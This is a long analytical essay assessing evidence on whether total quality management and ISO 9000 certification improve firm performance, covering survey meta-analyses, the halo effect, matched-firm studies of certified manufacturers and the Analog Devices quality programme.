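A team of five workers at U.S. Steel's plant in Gary, Indiana, investigated why carmakers were rejecting 2.6% of the steel they received. Much of the damage happened on the trucks, where fastenings cut into the coils of steel, and inexpensive plastic protectors reduced it. Some of the rejected steel was good, but a customer had mistaken a white powdery residue for a defect. The rejection rate fell to 0.6%. More inspection at the mill could not have achieved this, because the steel was sound when it left.

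The other examples also involve simple changes. Clerks at a US Navy depot found that incorrect data entry was the main cause of delays in travel orders, and that their database already held more than 80% of the data. They simplified the form and cut the turnaround time from about six weeks to about three days. At Federal Express, casual workers were making mistakes when they sorted late parcels, so a team painted numbered squares on the floor and matched them to instruction posters on the wall. The company saved $600,000 in late-delivery refunds in the first year. Rosett and Rosett value the improvement at $6 million, using a 10% discount rate and the generous assumption that the saving lasts forever.

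All of these teams come from a competition that received more than 2,200 nominations, so they show how TQM can work when it goes well. We can't tell from them how many teams found no cause, or found one that was too expensive to remove.

### Surveys of separate practices

If a few parts of TQM produce most of its benefits, a firm could adopt those and skip the rest. Powell (1995), in *Total quality management as competitive advantage*, tested which parts those might be. He started from the theory that a firm can stay ahead only if it has something its competitors cannot easily copy. Any company can buy a training course or compare its methods with a leading firm's (benchmarking), but the way people in another company treat each other is harder to copy.

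Powell's findings fit the theory. Quality training, process improvement and benchmarking did not generally produce an advantage over competitors, but an open culture, employee empowerment and executive commitment could. He concluded that firms with these last three features can outperform competitors whether or not they adopt TQM.

Powell's result is about getting ahead of competitors, but a manager may still have reason to adopt training and process improvement to avoid falling behind. If competitors improve equally, the gain goes to customers, though a firm that had refused to improve might have lost those customers.

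Dow, Samson and Ford (1999) looked at the quality that firms achieved and found that benchmarking, cellular work teams, advanced manufacturing technologies and close supplier relations did not contribute to superior quality. This is more troubling for TQM than Powell's result, because price competition can take away the profit from a better process without making the products worse.

Douglas and Judge (2001), in *Total quality management implementation and competitive advantage*, measured how far organisations had adopted TQM practices overall. They found relatively strong support for a link with competitive advantage, and some signs that the link depended on the organisation's structure. All three results could be true, since a firm's total score can correlate with success even if several of the practices in it contribute nothing.

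### What the pooled surveys found

*A meta-analysis of the effect of TQM on competitive advantage* (El Shenawy, Baker and Lemak, 2007) combined the results of 51 studies, which reduces the effect of chance differences between samples. It examined five components of TQM: leadership, teams, culture, training and process efficiency. Each component on its own explained roughly 60% of the variation in competitive advantage.

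The five components must overlap heavily, because if each explained a separate 60%, the total would be 300%. El Shenawy and colleagues found strong correlations between them. If the firms that report good training are nearly always the ones that report committed leaders, no calculation can show which of the two helped. El Shenawy and colleagues could not fit a statistically significant model with all five components, so they could not determine which mattered most. The same problem can affect a single survey like Powell's, where a practice may seem useless only because its effect has been attributed to a closely related one.

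*Re-examining the quality management and firm performance relationships* (Prashar, 2024) pooled 135 samples from 31 countries, with 30,015 firm observations. The strength of the association between quality management and firm performance varied by practice and by kind of performance. It was also stronger in countries whose cultures value collective behaviour, an equal distribution of power and clear rules.

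*The Effect of Total Quality Management on Organisational Performance* (2026), a review by researchers at the University of Novi Sad in Serbia, covers surveys from 2015 onwards. Its main estimate, from 92 studies, is an average standardised path coefficient of 0.367. A firm that scores one standard deviation higher on TQM than another, and is otherwise alike in the respects the study measured, should therefore perform 0.367 standard deviations better. If TQM were the only influence in the model, it would account for about 13% of the differences in performance (0.367 squared).

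The average is fairly precise, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.283 to 0.452, but results vary widely between studies. The review estimates that the true effect in a new study could lie anywhere from −0.41 to 1.14. If effects were normally distributed with that spread, TQM would be associated with worse performance in about 18% of settings. But only 5.2% of the 460 relationships counted in the review were negative, so the interval probably makes negative relationships look more common than the surveys suggest. Still, a manager can't assume that the average applies to a particular firm.

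The coefficient also depends on which kind of performance the researchers asked about:

| Kind of performance | Average coefficient |
|---|---|
| Overall or mixed | 0.430 |
| Quality | 0.419 |
| Operations | 0.350 |
| Sustainability | 0.324 |
| Innovation | 0.266 |
| Financial | 0.253 |

The order fits the claim by TQM's advocates that quality improves first and only part of the gain shows up in financial results. However, the differences between the six averages are not statistically significant. According to the review, Prashar found the smallest average effect for financial performance, which makes profit's low ranking a little more credible.

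Studies that gave each firm one overall TQM score had an average coefficient of 0.408, while those that measured separate practices had averages between 0.107 and 0.219. The review advises managers to introduce TQM as a whole, because picking single practices captures only a fraction of the benefit. But the coefficient for the overall score could be higher even if the practices don't strengthen each other. Suppose six practices each have a coefficient of 0.1 and don't interact. A firm that scores one standard deviation higher on all six should perform 0.6 standard deviations better, which is the sum of the separate effects. A manager who introduced only one of them would still get that practice's full benefit.

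The separate averages also weaken Powell's conclusion that the tools and techniques contribute little. Supplier management and the use of quality data had small positive coefficients that varied less between studies than those of other practices, as one would expect if both help a little almost everywhere.

The review concludes that TQM "consistently improves organisational performance". Surveys of this kind can't establish that, because nearly all of them questioned each firm only once and so can't show whether TQM came before success or after it. The review acknowledges this limitation. It also acknowledges that the answers about TQM and performance often come from the same source, which may be a more serious problem.

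### One manager answering both questions

A Spanish survey shows how researchers usually collect these data. For *Why and How TQM Leads to Performance Improvements*, García-Bernal and Ramírez-Alesón sent questionnaires to 3,951 firms in 2005, asking either the chief executive or the quality manager about both the firm's use of TQM and its results. They received 208 usable replies, about 5% of the total, and 58% of these came from quality managers. They concluded that TQM improves operational performance and that shareholders, customers, employees and society all benefit.

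Most of the people who answered were therefore judging the success of their own work. Quality managers who were less positive about TQM would also have had less reason to fill in a long questionnaire about it. Anonymity probably made the replies more honest, but it also meant that nobody could check a firm's answers against its published accounts.

Even honest managers can create a false correlation between TQM and performance if some rate both generously and others rate both strictly. Suppose that TQM has no connection with performance, and that one third of the variation in each set of ratings comes from how generous the respondents are. The two sets of ratings will then have a correlation of 0.33. That is close to the average path coefficient of 0.367 in the 2026 review, although a path coefficient isn't the same as a correlation. Nobody knows what the real share is, but the example shows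 that a moderate effect in surveys like these could come entirely from differences in how generously people rate.

Adding more surveys does not correct a fault that most of the published studies share. The 2026 review calculates that it would take about 90,000 unpublished studies with null results to make its average statistically insignificant. This is a good answer to the worry that researchers hid their failures, but it does not address the shared fault.

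### The halo effect

Success can also change what people believe about a company. In 1920 the psychologist Edward Thorndike identified the halo effect, in which people draw specific conclusions from a general impression. *Misunderstanding the Nature of Company Performance* (Rosenzweig, 2007) applied the idea to business research. Observers say that a profitable company has a clear strategy, motivated employees and a strong customer focus, then describe the same company as complacent and badly led when profits fall. Journalists praised Cisco Systems for its customer focus in the late 1990s and criticised its customer relations after the technology bubble burst, although Rosenzweig argues that the company had not changed much.

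The best evidence comes from experiments by Barry Staw, who later studied TQM as a management fashion. Staw had groups work on a task, then told some that they had done well and others that they had done badly, although the groups had performed about equally. Members who believed their group had succeeded remembered it as more cohesive, with better communication and more openness to change, than members who believed their group had failed. The difference in their descriptions came from what Staw had told them.

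This is a serious problem for Powell's conclusion. Rosenzweig points out that the halo effect is strongest for ambiguous qualities, such as culture and leadership, because people have little else to judge them by. A manager can check whether the company ran a training course or compared its costs with a competitor's. The manager can't so easily check whether the culture is open or the executives are committed, and will tend to say yes if the company is doing well. The halo effect alone would therefore produce the pattern Powell found, in which open culture and executive commitment look powerful and training and benchmarking look useless. Powell's explanation, that rivals find culture hard to copy, is also plausible, and his survey can't show which is right.

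The ranking of outcomes in the 2026 review has a similar weakness. Managers can rate "overall performance" generously because the term is vague, but when they report profits they have actual figures in mind. Even if TQM affected every kind of performance equally, the coefficients could be lowest for financial performance because those answers are the least inflated. The halo effect would also help explain why El Shenawy and colleagues could not separate the components of TQM, since a favourable impression of a company raises all its ratings together.

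Rosenzweig points out that a larger sample reduces random errors but not the halo effect, which biases answers in the same direction every time. Pooling the surveys therefore makes the estimate more precise but leaves this bias in place. Rosenzweig's examples are bestselling business books, including *In Search of Excellence* (1982), which named 43 outstanding American companies and identified eight practices they shared. One was staying close to the customer, which is also a principle of TQM. Over the next five years, profitability fell at 30 of the 35 companies with available figures. Some decline is normal after an exceptional period, but Rosenzweig thinks fewer companies would have declined if the book had found the real causes of their success.

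Easton and Jarrell's main result is much less vulnerable to these faults, because it is based on accounts and share prices, and a manager is unlikely to misremember whether the company started a TQM programme at all. Their finding about advanced programmes is less reliable, since the halo effect could have biased what managers said about the depth of their programmes.

None of the surveys can show which practices a firm should choose. To find out, researchers would have to record what firms do before anyone knows the results, preferably by counting things such as hours of training or problems solved by teams. They would then have to take the results from a source the same managers don't control.

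## Firms certified to ISO 9000

Studies of certified firms avoid part of the problem that makes the surveys unreliable, because researchers don't have to ask managers whether their firm has a quality programme and can take the results from company accounts or government records. In two large American studies, certified firms did better than similar uncertified firms. But in the larger study, much of the gain in profit came before certification, and researchers in several other countries found no gain.

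### What a certificate requires

Suppose welds break on 2% of the chairs a factory makes. Before certifying the factory, an auditor would want to see a written welding procedure, records of the breakages and evidence that somebody acted on them. Under TQM, the managers should also try to halve that rate by next year and ask customers whether they would prefer a lighter chair.

A certificate could also cover very different amounts of a firm's work. *A Review of the Impact of ISO 9000 and ISO 14000 Certifications* (Aba and Badar, 2013) describes early versions of the standard in which ISO 9001 covered everything from design to servicing, ISO 9002 left out design, and ISO 9003 covered only inspection and testing, the activity Deming wanted firms to depend on less. Corbett and colleagues cite research that found noticeable differences in how auditors interpreted ISO 14001, the environmental counterpart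 of ISO 9001, and expect some of the same variation in ISO 9000 audits.

Certification could raise profit by lowering costs. The firm should catch defects earlier, when they are cheaper to correct, and writing down procedures can reveal steps that are no longer needed. New employees can learn from the documents, so the firm depends less on what a few experienced people know. Certification could also raise sales, because some customers buy only from certified suppliers and others may bargain less hard with certified firms. But the firm pays auditors and often consultants, and its employees spend a lot of time preparing.

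### 554 American manufacturers

To find out whether the benefits exceeded the costs, Corbett and colleagues combined a database of the accounts of 7,238 publicly traded American manufacturers from 1987 to 1997 with a database of 21,482 certified sites. The merging took more than two years because the databases had no company number in common, so the researchers had to work out which company owned each site. They checked a random sample of 100 firms and found one error.

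The researchers identified 1,103 manufacturers that had received at least one certificate between 1990 and 1997, and treated the first certificate as the event. They dropped 310 for missing financial data, and others because no suitable comparison firm existed under one or more of the matching methods. This left 554 firms, about half of the original group. The results therefore exclude firms too unusual to have a close match.

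The main comparison paired each certified firm with one uncertified firm in the same industry that had a return on assets (ROA) within 10% of the certified firm's and assets between half and twice the certified firm's. Three years after certification, the certified firms' ROA was on average 3.9 percentage points higher than the event-study formula predicted from the base year, two years before certification. Their ROA had averaged 15.7% in the base year, so the gain was about a quarter of the starting level. The median gain was 2.6 points.

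Corbett and colleagues then repeated the calculation with other comparison firms. They matched on ROA alone or assets alone, and used either the single closest firm or the average of all firms that were close enough. The table gives the abnormal ROA since the base year, in percentage points.

| Matched by industry and | Comparison firms | Median by year of certification (554 firms) | Median three years later (147 firms) | Average three years later (147 firms) |
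|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROA and assets | one | 1.0 | 2.6 | 3.9 |
| ROA and assets | several | 1.6 | 3.0 | 4.1 |
| ROA | one | 2.6 | 3.8 | 9.0 |
| ROA | several | 3.6 | 5.0 | 7.0 |
| Assets | one | −0.2 | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| Assets | several | 1.1 | 1.2 | 2.3 |

All six medians three years after certification are positive and statistically significant, which is good reason to believe that certified firms outperformed other firms. The size of their advantage is much less certain, because the largest median is four times the smallest.

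### Why the comparison firms change the answer

The certified firms were unusually profitable before they began working towards certification. In the base year their average ROA was 15.7%, while firms matched only on assets earned 12.7% or 10.6%, depending on whether the researchers used one comparison firm or several. Very profitable firms tend to fall back towards their industry average, so comparing them with ordinary firms of the same size can understate a real gain.

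Matching only on ROA can create the opposite bias through reversion to the mean, and there were signs of this in the year before the base year. The certified firms lost ground to these comparison firms that year, by a median of 0.8 to 1.3 points, so part of their later lead was only a recovery. The single firms matched on ROA were also much smaller, with median assets of $72 million, compared with $219 million for the certified firms.

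When Corbett and colleagues matched firms on both ROA and assets, the relative decline disappeared. The medians of 2.6 and 3.0 points are therefore more reliable than the extremes of 1.2 and 5.0.

Another weakness of the 1.2-point result is that the certified firms had already gained a median of almost 1 point on the groups of similar-sized firms in the year before the base year. If they had continued at that pace, they would have been nearly 5 points ahead after five years, so this comparison doesn't show that certification added to a lead that was already growing. Corbett and colleagues reply that the earlier gain was small and appeared inconsistently across the six methods, so it can't explain the whole result. That is fair for the methods that match on ROA, which show little or no earlier gain.

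The measured gain also depends on whether each certified firm is compared with one firm or several. If a single comparison firm has a strike or a successful new product, the full change in its profit enters the comparison. Such events largely cancel out in an average of several firms. Among firms matched on assets, the median gain three years after certification falls from 3.6 points to 1.2 when the researchers replace the single match with a group.

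### Why only 147 firms remain by the third year

Corbett and colleagues had 363 firms for the first year after certification, 233 for the second and 147 for the third. The number fell because the accounts ended in 1997, so a firm first certified in 1996 could have at most one later year of results, and only firms certified by 1994 could have three. Some firms may also have disappeared from the database because they failed or were bought.

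The shrinking sample makes the gain appear to keep growing after certification. In the main comparison, the average gain was 2.1 points by the year of certification and 3.9 points three years later. But the average yearly changes over those three years were −0.3, +0.4 and −0.5 points, a small net loss. The average gain rose because the firms with long records had gained more than the others.

The published averages give an idea of how much more. The 147 firms were 3.9 points ahead in the third year after losing about 0.5 points during it, so they must have been about 4.5 points ahead in the second year. All 233 firms with a second year averaged 3.2 points ahead in that year, so the 86 without a third year must have been only about 1.0 point ahead. The highest figures in the study therefore describe firms that certified in the early 1990s, and a firm that certified a year or two later had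 less reason to expect a lead that large.

### Gains before the certificate

In the main comparison, the clearest single gain came between the year before certification and the year of certification, when ROA rose by 1.5 points more at the certified firms than at the comparison firms. Corbett and colleagues found no further abnormal improvement after that. Against several comparison firms matched on ROA alone, the certified firms kept gaining, by about 1 point a year at the median in the second and third years, but this is one of the methods where there is a sign that the comparison firms had been lucky.

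An early gain makes sense if the benefit comes from preparing for certification. A firm corrects problems while it writes its procedures, so its costs can fall before an auditor visits. If the benefit came from showing customers the certificate, most of it should have come later.

The changes in costs and sales also suggest internal improvement. The certified firms' cost of goods sold started at 63% of sales, and by the third year it had fallen 3.3 percentage points more than at the comparison firms. Sales grew faster for a while around certification, but assets grew too, so sales per dollar of assets did not rise for long. Hendricks and Singhal found weaker evidence on costs than on sales among award winners, so the certified firms fit Deming's argument better.

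However, a lower ratio of costs to sales doesn't prove that a firm has become more efficient. A firm that spends $63 on goods it sells for $100 can lower the ratio to 60% either by cutting the cost to $60 or by raising the price to $105. If certified suppliers could charge more, some of the apparent saving came from higher prices.

Other events in the same two years could also have raised profits. For example, American firms that exported more to Europe were more likely to seek certification, and fast-growing European demand would have raised their profits even without it. Corbett and colleagues knew of no evidence that European demand grew faster. They also point out that the gains often began in the years just before each firm's own certification, whatever the calendar year. A general export boom is therefore unlikely to explain the gains, but a new manager who reorganises the factory and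 applies for a certificate would produce the same pattern.

Corbett and colleagues think the gain is too large for certification to have caused all of it. They suggest that certification prompts capable firms to make improvements they could have made anyway. They also noticed that many certified firms' ROA hardly rose, while the comparison firms' ROA fell substantially. Certification may therefore have helped firms keep their profitability, which is what one would expect from a public standard that competitors can also adopt. But they are cautious about this observation too, because of the shrinking sample.

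Aba, Badar and Hayden (2015), in *Impact of ISO 9001 certification on firms financial operating performance*, found similar timing in 397 American firms certified between 1991 and 2002. Operating income relative to assets improved significantly from the year before certification to the year of certification. The certified firms did better than matched firms, but they did not improve significantly in the three years after certification. The sample probably shares many firms with the earlier study, so the result is only partly independent confirmation.

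### Small firms in California

In *Quality Management and Job Quality*, Levine and Toffel (2010) studied Californian firms with a single plant, which avoided the mismatch between certified sites and company-wide accounts. They examined employment, payroll and injury records as well as sales because they wanted to know how certification affected employees.

Few firms adopted ISO 9001. Adoption was more likely at firms with higher sales and payrolls, and less likely where the work was dangerous. Levine and Toffel used these and other characteristics to calculate each firm's probability of adopting the standard in a given year, then paired each adopter with a non-adopter that had a similar probability. The typical adopter in these pairs had about 25 employees and annual sales of about $3 million. Sales had grown by about 20% in both groups in the years before the match, so the adopters weren't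 already growing faster.

By 2003, 0.5% of the adopters and 7.1% of the matched firms had disappeared. In a sample of 1,244 firms, that is roughly 3 adopters and 44 others. A difference this large is unlikely to be chance, but an estimate based on three failures is very imprecise. If certification caused the whole difference, documented procedures would have prevented more than nine out of ten business failures, which is hard to believe.

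Selection is a more natural explanation for most of the difference. An owner who plans to retire or expects to lose the main customer has little reason to spend a year preparing for an audit. Levine and Toffel tested for one form of selection by comparing the firms' credit ratings and how promptly they paid their bills. Adopters and matched firms looked about equally healthy in the year of the match. The matched firms were therefore probably not already in visible financial trouble, but the comparison could not account for their owners' plans.

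Among the surviving firms, employment grew about 10% more at the adopters than in the comparison group, sales about 9% more and payroll about 18% more. These differences may understate the adopters' advantage, since more of the weak firms had dropped out of the comparison group. Because sales and employment grew by similar amounts, sales per employee did not clearly rise relative to the comparison group, but pay per employee rose about 7% more (1.18 divided by 1.10).

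The rise in payroll was good for employees but may not have been good for owners. At the typical adopter, payroll was about a third of sales before certification. If payroll then rises by 18% and sales by 9%, payroll grows to about 36% of sales, and the owner earns less on each dollar of sales unless the firm cuts other costs, such as materials. Levine and Toffel did not measure profit, so we can't tell from their study whether firms made such savings.

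Injury rates at the adopters fell slightly, but total injury costs did not. Certification may not have caused the fall. Before the match, injuries had been rising at the adopters but not at the matched firms, so the adopters' injury rates may just have returned to their usual level.

Levine and Toffel found no earlier study of the standard's effect on product quality. This gap is strange because certification is supposed to raise firms' profits by reducing the number of defective products they make. These studies measure profits, sales and jobs, but not defects.

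### Studies that found selection and no later gain

Heras, Dick and Casadesús (2002), in *ISO 9000 Registration's Impact on Sales and Profitability*, compared firms' performance before and after certification in the Basque region of Spain. As Corbett and colleagues summarise it, more profitable firms were more likely to seek certification, but certification did not make them more profitable. In a survey published a year earlier by Casadesús, Giménez and Heras, though, Basque companies had reported substantial operational and financial benefits. Comparing only the profits of certified and uncertified firms would have seemed to support those reports, because the firms that sought certification tended to be more profitable already.

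Other researchers found no effect in Spain and Brazil. Another Spanish study found that share prices rose on the day of certification, but not over a longer period. According to Aba and Badar, Martínez-Costa and Martínez-Lorente (2008) found that earnings and return on assets were considerably lower in the three years after certification, and operating costs were higher.

The conflict with the American results may be partly due to when the measurements began. A study that measures only from certification onwards includes any gains made during the preparations in its baseline. In Corbett and colleagues' main comparison, ROA fell slightly relative to the comparison firms in the first year after certification. If they had started measuring from that point, they might also have concluded that certification didn't pay. But a late start can't explain a large fall in profit, so the Spanish firms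 either spent more on certification than it was worth or were hurt by something else.

Some researchers cite a Danish study by Haversjo (2000) as another example of profitable firms choosing certification, whereas Aba and Badar report that it found certified firms' rates of return rose together with their sales. Both descriptions could be right if the firms that applied were already growing.

The evidence that an ISO 9000 certificate raises profit depends much more heavily on Corbett and colleagues than a count of the studies for and against suggests. Aba and Badar name three studies that showed better results at certified companies, but two of these are Hendricks and Singhal's research on award winners and Easton and Jarrell's on firms that adopted TQM. They also list the Basque study among those with a negative effect, although it found no gain rather than a loss.

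### The certificate as a signal

A certificate could be worth having even if preparing for it improved nothing. Terlaak and King (2006), in *The Effect of Certification with the ISO 9000 Quality Management Standard*, argue that it works as a signal to customers, who often can't see how well a supplier runs its factory but can check whether it is certified.

Certification is an informative signal only if it costs good firms less than bad ones. Suppose a certificate brings in contracts worth $100,000 in profit. A well-organised firm mostly has to write down what it already does, which costs it $50,000. A badly organised firm would first have to rebuild its processes, which would cost it $300,000. Only the well-organised firm will apply, so customers are right to trust the certificate, even though no product has improved. The same selection makes it harder for researchers to measure whether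 certification improves firms.

If certification is mainly a signal, a firm's sales should rise after it is certified, but its efficiency needn't change. Terlaak and King found sales growth that partly fits this prediction. The Californian firms fit it too, since they sold more and hired more people without a clear rise in productivity. Corbett and colleagues also cite a study of share prices in which small American firms gained when they announced their first certificate and larger firms did not. Investors and customers usually know less about small firms, so they should learn more from a small firm's certificate.

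The lower cost ratio of the American manufacturers fits the theory less well, unless it came from higher prices. Researchers have also found some evidence that ISO 9000 certification improves environmental performance, which suggests that firms change how they produce things. Certification can both improve a firm and advertise it, and the balance between these two effects may differ between large listed manufacturers and Californian firms with 25 employees.

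To judge Deming's advice, we need to know whether a certified firm's extra profit comes from fewer defects or from showing customers the certificate, though a manager may not care which. Profit from signalling is not evidence that a firm gains by preventing defects instead of sorting out defective products afterward.

### Going beyond the minimum, and going early

Naveh and Marcus (2004), in *When Does ISO 9000 Quality Assurance Standard Lead to Performance Improvements?*, surveyed American firms in detail about how they put the standard into practice. They found that firms benefited more from certification when they went beyond its requirements. In another survey, Terziovski and colleagues found that firms with a broader set of reasons for seeking the certificate reported better performance. These results fit the idea that how a firm puts the standard into practice matters more than the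 certificate itself. However, both surveys are open to the halo effect, and firms with the time and money to exceed the requirements may have been doing well already. If the surveys are right, results varied widely among the certified firms behind Corbett and colleagues' averages.

*ISO 9000 Practices and Financial Performance* (Benner and Veloso, 2008) found that early adopters also gained more. The signalling theory predicts this. The first certified supplier in an industry stands out, but once nearly every supplier has a certificate, customers learn little from it and a firm may need one just to be considered. Late adopters are also more likely to certify because a customer insists, and they may do only what the auditor requires.

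The results for the American manufacturers support this only partly. Two years after certification, the earliest firms to certify had gained about 4.5 points, compared with about 1.0 for those that certified slightly later. In the year of certification, however, the last firms to certify had gained almost as much as the others, about 2.0 points compared with 2.2. Certifying early may have made the gain last longer without making it larger at the start, but these groups are too small and varied for a firm conclusion.

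A firm that certifies now can hardly be an early adopter, since Global STD's *ISO Survey 2024* (2025) reports 1,474,118 ISO 9001 certificates covering 2,321,640 sites. According to OTS's *Die wichtigste Qualitätsnorm der Welt ist neu* (2026), a revised ISO 9001 with more emphasis on leadership and quality culture appeared on 16 September 2026, and certified organisations have three years to switch.

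The same announcement, from the Austrian standards body that sells the standard, cites a model based on 30 European countries in which losing all ISO 9001 certificates would reduce GDP by 4.9%. That is a much larger benefit than any study of firms could support. Countries with many exporting manufacturers are likely to have both more certificates and higher incomes, so selection is a problem here as well. And if a certificate helps a firm mainly by winning customers from uncertified competitors, certification adds much less to the economy than to the firm, because the competitors lose what the firm gains.

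## Analog Devices, where quality rose and profits fell

The studies of award winners, adopters and certified firms mostly measure profits without counting defects, so they can't show at which step fewer defects fail to lead to higher profits. Three MIT researchers could trace every step at Analog Devices, an American maker of integrated circuits. *Unanticipated Side Effects of Successful Quality Programs* (Sterman, Repenning and Kofman, 1994) describes a TQM programme that cut defects by nine tenths while the company's profits and share price fell. The researchers argue that the programme's success helped cause the fall.

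### What improved and what didn't

Analog's chips convert between analog signals, such as sound, and digital data. Manufacturers put them in disk drives, compact disc players and medical instruments. Analog tried to be first to market with the best-performing chips, and its sales grew by an average of 27% a year from its founding to the early 1980s. Then it missed its five-year goals by a wide margin. Ray Stata, the founder and chief executive, blamed the company's management, including himself, rather than the economy.

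Stata (1989) recalls in *Organizational Learning* that Analog began using quality methods in 1983. Managers read books and went to seminars, but three years later they had made little progress and did not know what rate of improvement to aim for. Stata then hired Art Schneiderman, an experienced quality consultant. From 1987 the company trained its staff in TQM, set targets for each process and compared the divisions on a scorecard that also affected their bonuses.

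| Measure | Start of the programme | July 1990 | July 1992 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defects per million products shipped | 500 | 50 | 50 |
| Orders delivered on time | 70% | 96% | 89% |
| Yield (share of chips that work) | 26% | 51% | 49% |

Analog also shortened the time it took to manufacture a chip from 15 weeks to 8 by 1990. But operating income fell from $46.6 million in 1985 to $6.2 million in 1990, and the share price fell from $24 in July 1987 to about $6 in November 1990. That year Analog cut its workforce by nearly 12%, in the first layoffs in its history, and moved about 150 manufacturing jobs to the Philippines and Taiwan.

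A chip industry recession that began around 1989 explains some of this. It can't easily explain all of it, because between 1987 and 1990 Analog did worse than the rest of the industry in revenue growth, profit and net worth.

### The half-life rule

Analog set its targets with a rule that Schneiderman, in *Origin of Schneiderman's Half-life Method*, says he discovered on a flight home from Japan in 1984. He was looking at figures from Yokogawa Hewlett-Packard, where a team had spent years reducing soldering defects on circuit boards. When he redrew the graph on a logarithmic scale, the first three years formed a straight line. The defects had halved every 3.6 months, however few were left. In general:

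defects(t) = starting defects × 0.5^(t / half-life)

The rate of improvement stays constant if a team keeps repeating the same routine of ranking the causes of defects, removing the biggest, checking the result and moving on to the next. Sterman and colleagues calculate the monthly rate by multiplying the share of defects removed in each round by the number of rounds per month. A team that removes 10% of defects in each monthly round has a half-life of about 7 months (0.69 divided by 0.10). If each round takes two months and removes only 5%, the half-life is about 28 months.

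Simple manufacturing processes have short half-lives because the people who run a machine can change a setting and see the effect at once. Product development has longer ones because it involves several departments, customers and suppliers, and its experiments are slow. Schneiderman reports in strategy+business' *Are There Limits to Total Quality Management?* that, across nearly 100 examples, organisational complexity slowed improvement almost three times as much as technical complexity. After halving its defects more than seven times, the soldering team found that most of the remaining ones came from the design of the boards. It then had to involve the designers, and its half-life rose to about 8 months.

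Suppose a factory with a half-life of 9 months and a product development department with a half-life of 36 months each start with 100 problems. After three years, the factory has gone through four half-lives and has about 6 problems left (100 × 0.5^4). Product development has gone through one and still has 50.

Even 36 months may be optimistic for chips. A new chip can take three to five years to reach the market, and it can be another two before it is clear whether it sells. By then, Schneiderman argues, conditions have changed so much that the developers learn little from comparing the result with the plan. He suggests tracking the development process itself, for example by counting missed milestones.

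The half-life rule fits some of Analog's results better than others. If the programme began in January 1987, the half-life was about 13 months for defects in shipped products and about 14 months for late deliveries. But the share of chips that failed fell only from 74% to 49%, which implies a half-life of nearly six years. That is a cut of a third, though it sounds much better when reported as a rise in yield from 26% to 51%. The rule can still hold if many of the failures were unavoidable, and Sterman and colleagues include a minimum defect level in their version.

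Compton, Dunlap and Heim (1992), in *Improving Quality Through the Concept of Learning Curves*, doubted that improvement should be measured against time. In standard learning-curve theory, a factory improves with the number of units it has made, so a constant half-life in months would require a constant rate of production, which is rare. For the dozen or so products they examined, two differently shaped curves generally fit about equally well. Stata took the opposite view, pointing out that Japanese carmakers had learned faster than American ones from a smaller total output. Schneiderman had collected exemplary projects, so an ordinary team should expect slower progress. None of this much affects the explanation of what happened at Analog, which requires only that factories improve faster than product development.

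### How the improvement undermined itself

Analog's managers wanted early successes to persuade sceptical employees, so they gave most help to projects that seemed likely to succeed quickly, mainly in manufacturing. Many engineers thought TQM could not improve product development and asked for little help. They then saw no results that might have changed their minds, and the gap between manufacturing and product development widened.

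Better yield and shorter cycle times roughly doubled the company's production capacity, so Analog no longer needed a new chip factory on which it had expected to spend about $100 million. But it had to sell many more chips to use the extra capacity. Sales of a typical new product doubled each year for the first several years and levelled off after six to eight. Fast growth therefore depended on a steady supply of new products, and Analog was not developing them any faster. Better quality also didn't bring a lasting gain in market share, because competitors were adopting TQM too.

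According to Sterman and colleagues, a firm can avoid layoffs only if productivity grows no faster than sales growth plus the share of employees who leave voluntarily each year. In Analog's best years, sales grew by 27% and 10% to 20% of employees left, so it could absorb productivity growth of around 40%. By the end of the 1980s, sales were growing by less than 10% and fewer than 5% of employees left. A firm with sales growth of 8%, departures of 4% and productivity growth of 20% would have about 8% too many employees after one year.

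Analog's way of setting prices made the problem worse. The company multiplied a chip's production cost by a customary figure of a little over two, which had always covered research, sales and administration (the indirect costs) and left a profit. Between 1985 and 1989 production costs fell quickly and prices fell with them, while indirect costs fell much more slowly. The starting prices and costs below are invented, but they fit the company's actual percentage changes.

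| Per chip | 1985 | 1989 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | $100.00 | $83.00 | −17% |
| Production cost | $47.00 | $39.50 | −16% |
| Indirect costs | $40.00 | $36.40 | −9% |
| Operating profit | $13.00 | $7.10 | −45% |

Every cost in the table fell, yet the profit on each chip almost halved. Customers received the whole saving from the factory and more.

Investment analysts saw indirect costs rising as a share of total costs and criticised Analog for failing to control them. The share price fell so far that a buyer could have recovered the cost of a controlling stake from about three years of the company's cash flow. Analog's managers responded to the threat of a takeover by consolidating operations and laying people off.

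The number of improvement teams had been growing until then. Schneiderman told the researchers that afterwards "people didn't want to improve so much that their job would be eliminated." The reorganisation also left managers with less time to support the teams. Analog had been first on Hewlett-Packard's list of its ten best suppliers in 1989, but according to Schneiderman it was second on the list of the ten worst after the programme stalled.

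Schneiderman's strategy+business article gives a different account of the slowdown. Progress levelled off after nearly four years, and the 21 senior executives who looked into it blamed their own failure to show commitment to TQM. When Schneiderman suggested that they each use TQM methods on the most critical issue they faced, almost all refused. Both accounts could be true, since executives in a financial crisis have little time for quality projects. The teams may also have been running out of easy problems, as the soldering team did.

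### Testing the explanation with a simulation

Sterman and colleagues built a computer model of Analog because they could not rerun the company's history with different decisions. The model calculates production, prices, profits, the stock price, product development and the percentage of employees committed to TQM, which all affect one another. In the model, commitment spreads when employees see good results and shrinks when they lack support or fear for their jobs. Only five data series, including wage costs and the demand for electronics, come from outside the model.

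The researchers compared the model with 12 series of real data, mostly from 1985 to 1991, and found average errors of 3% to 22%. The simulated layoffs came in mid-1990, about when the real ones did. The model tracked revenue very well but operating income less closely, because a small error in revenue or costs produces a large error in the difference between them.

They then changed one decision at a time. Without TQM, the simulated company did far worse, with revenue more than 80% lower by the start of 1991 and major layoffs as early as 1989. The 80% figure deserves little trust, because the speed of the collapse depends on how fast they assumed competitors would adopt TQM. Comparing the company with and without TQM is still the right approach, because the fall in profits after Analog adopted TQM doesn't mean profits would have been higher without it.

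Deming told managers to drive out fear, so the researchers also simulated a promise never to lay anyone off. Profits and the share price were lower at first than in the original simulation, but by 1993 quality and profits were higher. A real company might have been taken over before the benefits arrived. Commitment in manufacturing still fell from nearly 100% in 1988 to 50% in 1991, because managers were preoccupied with the financial crisis. The researchers then assumed that Analog could lay people off without hurting morale or distracting managers. Improvement continued, but the financial crisis still came. A real company could only reduce the damage, for example by keeping or transferring the employees who had improved quality most.

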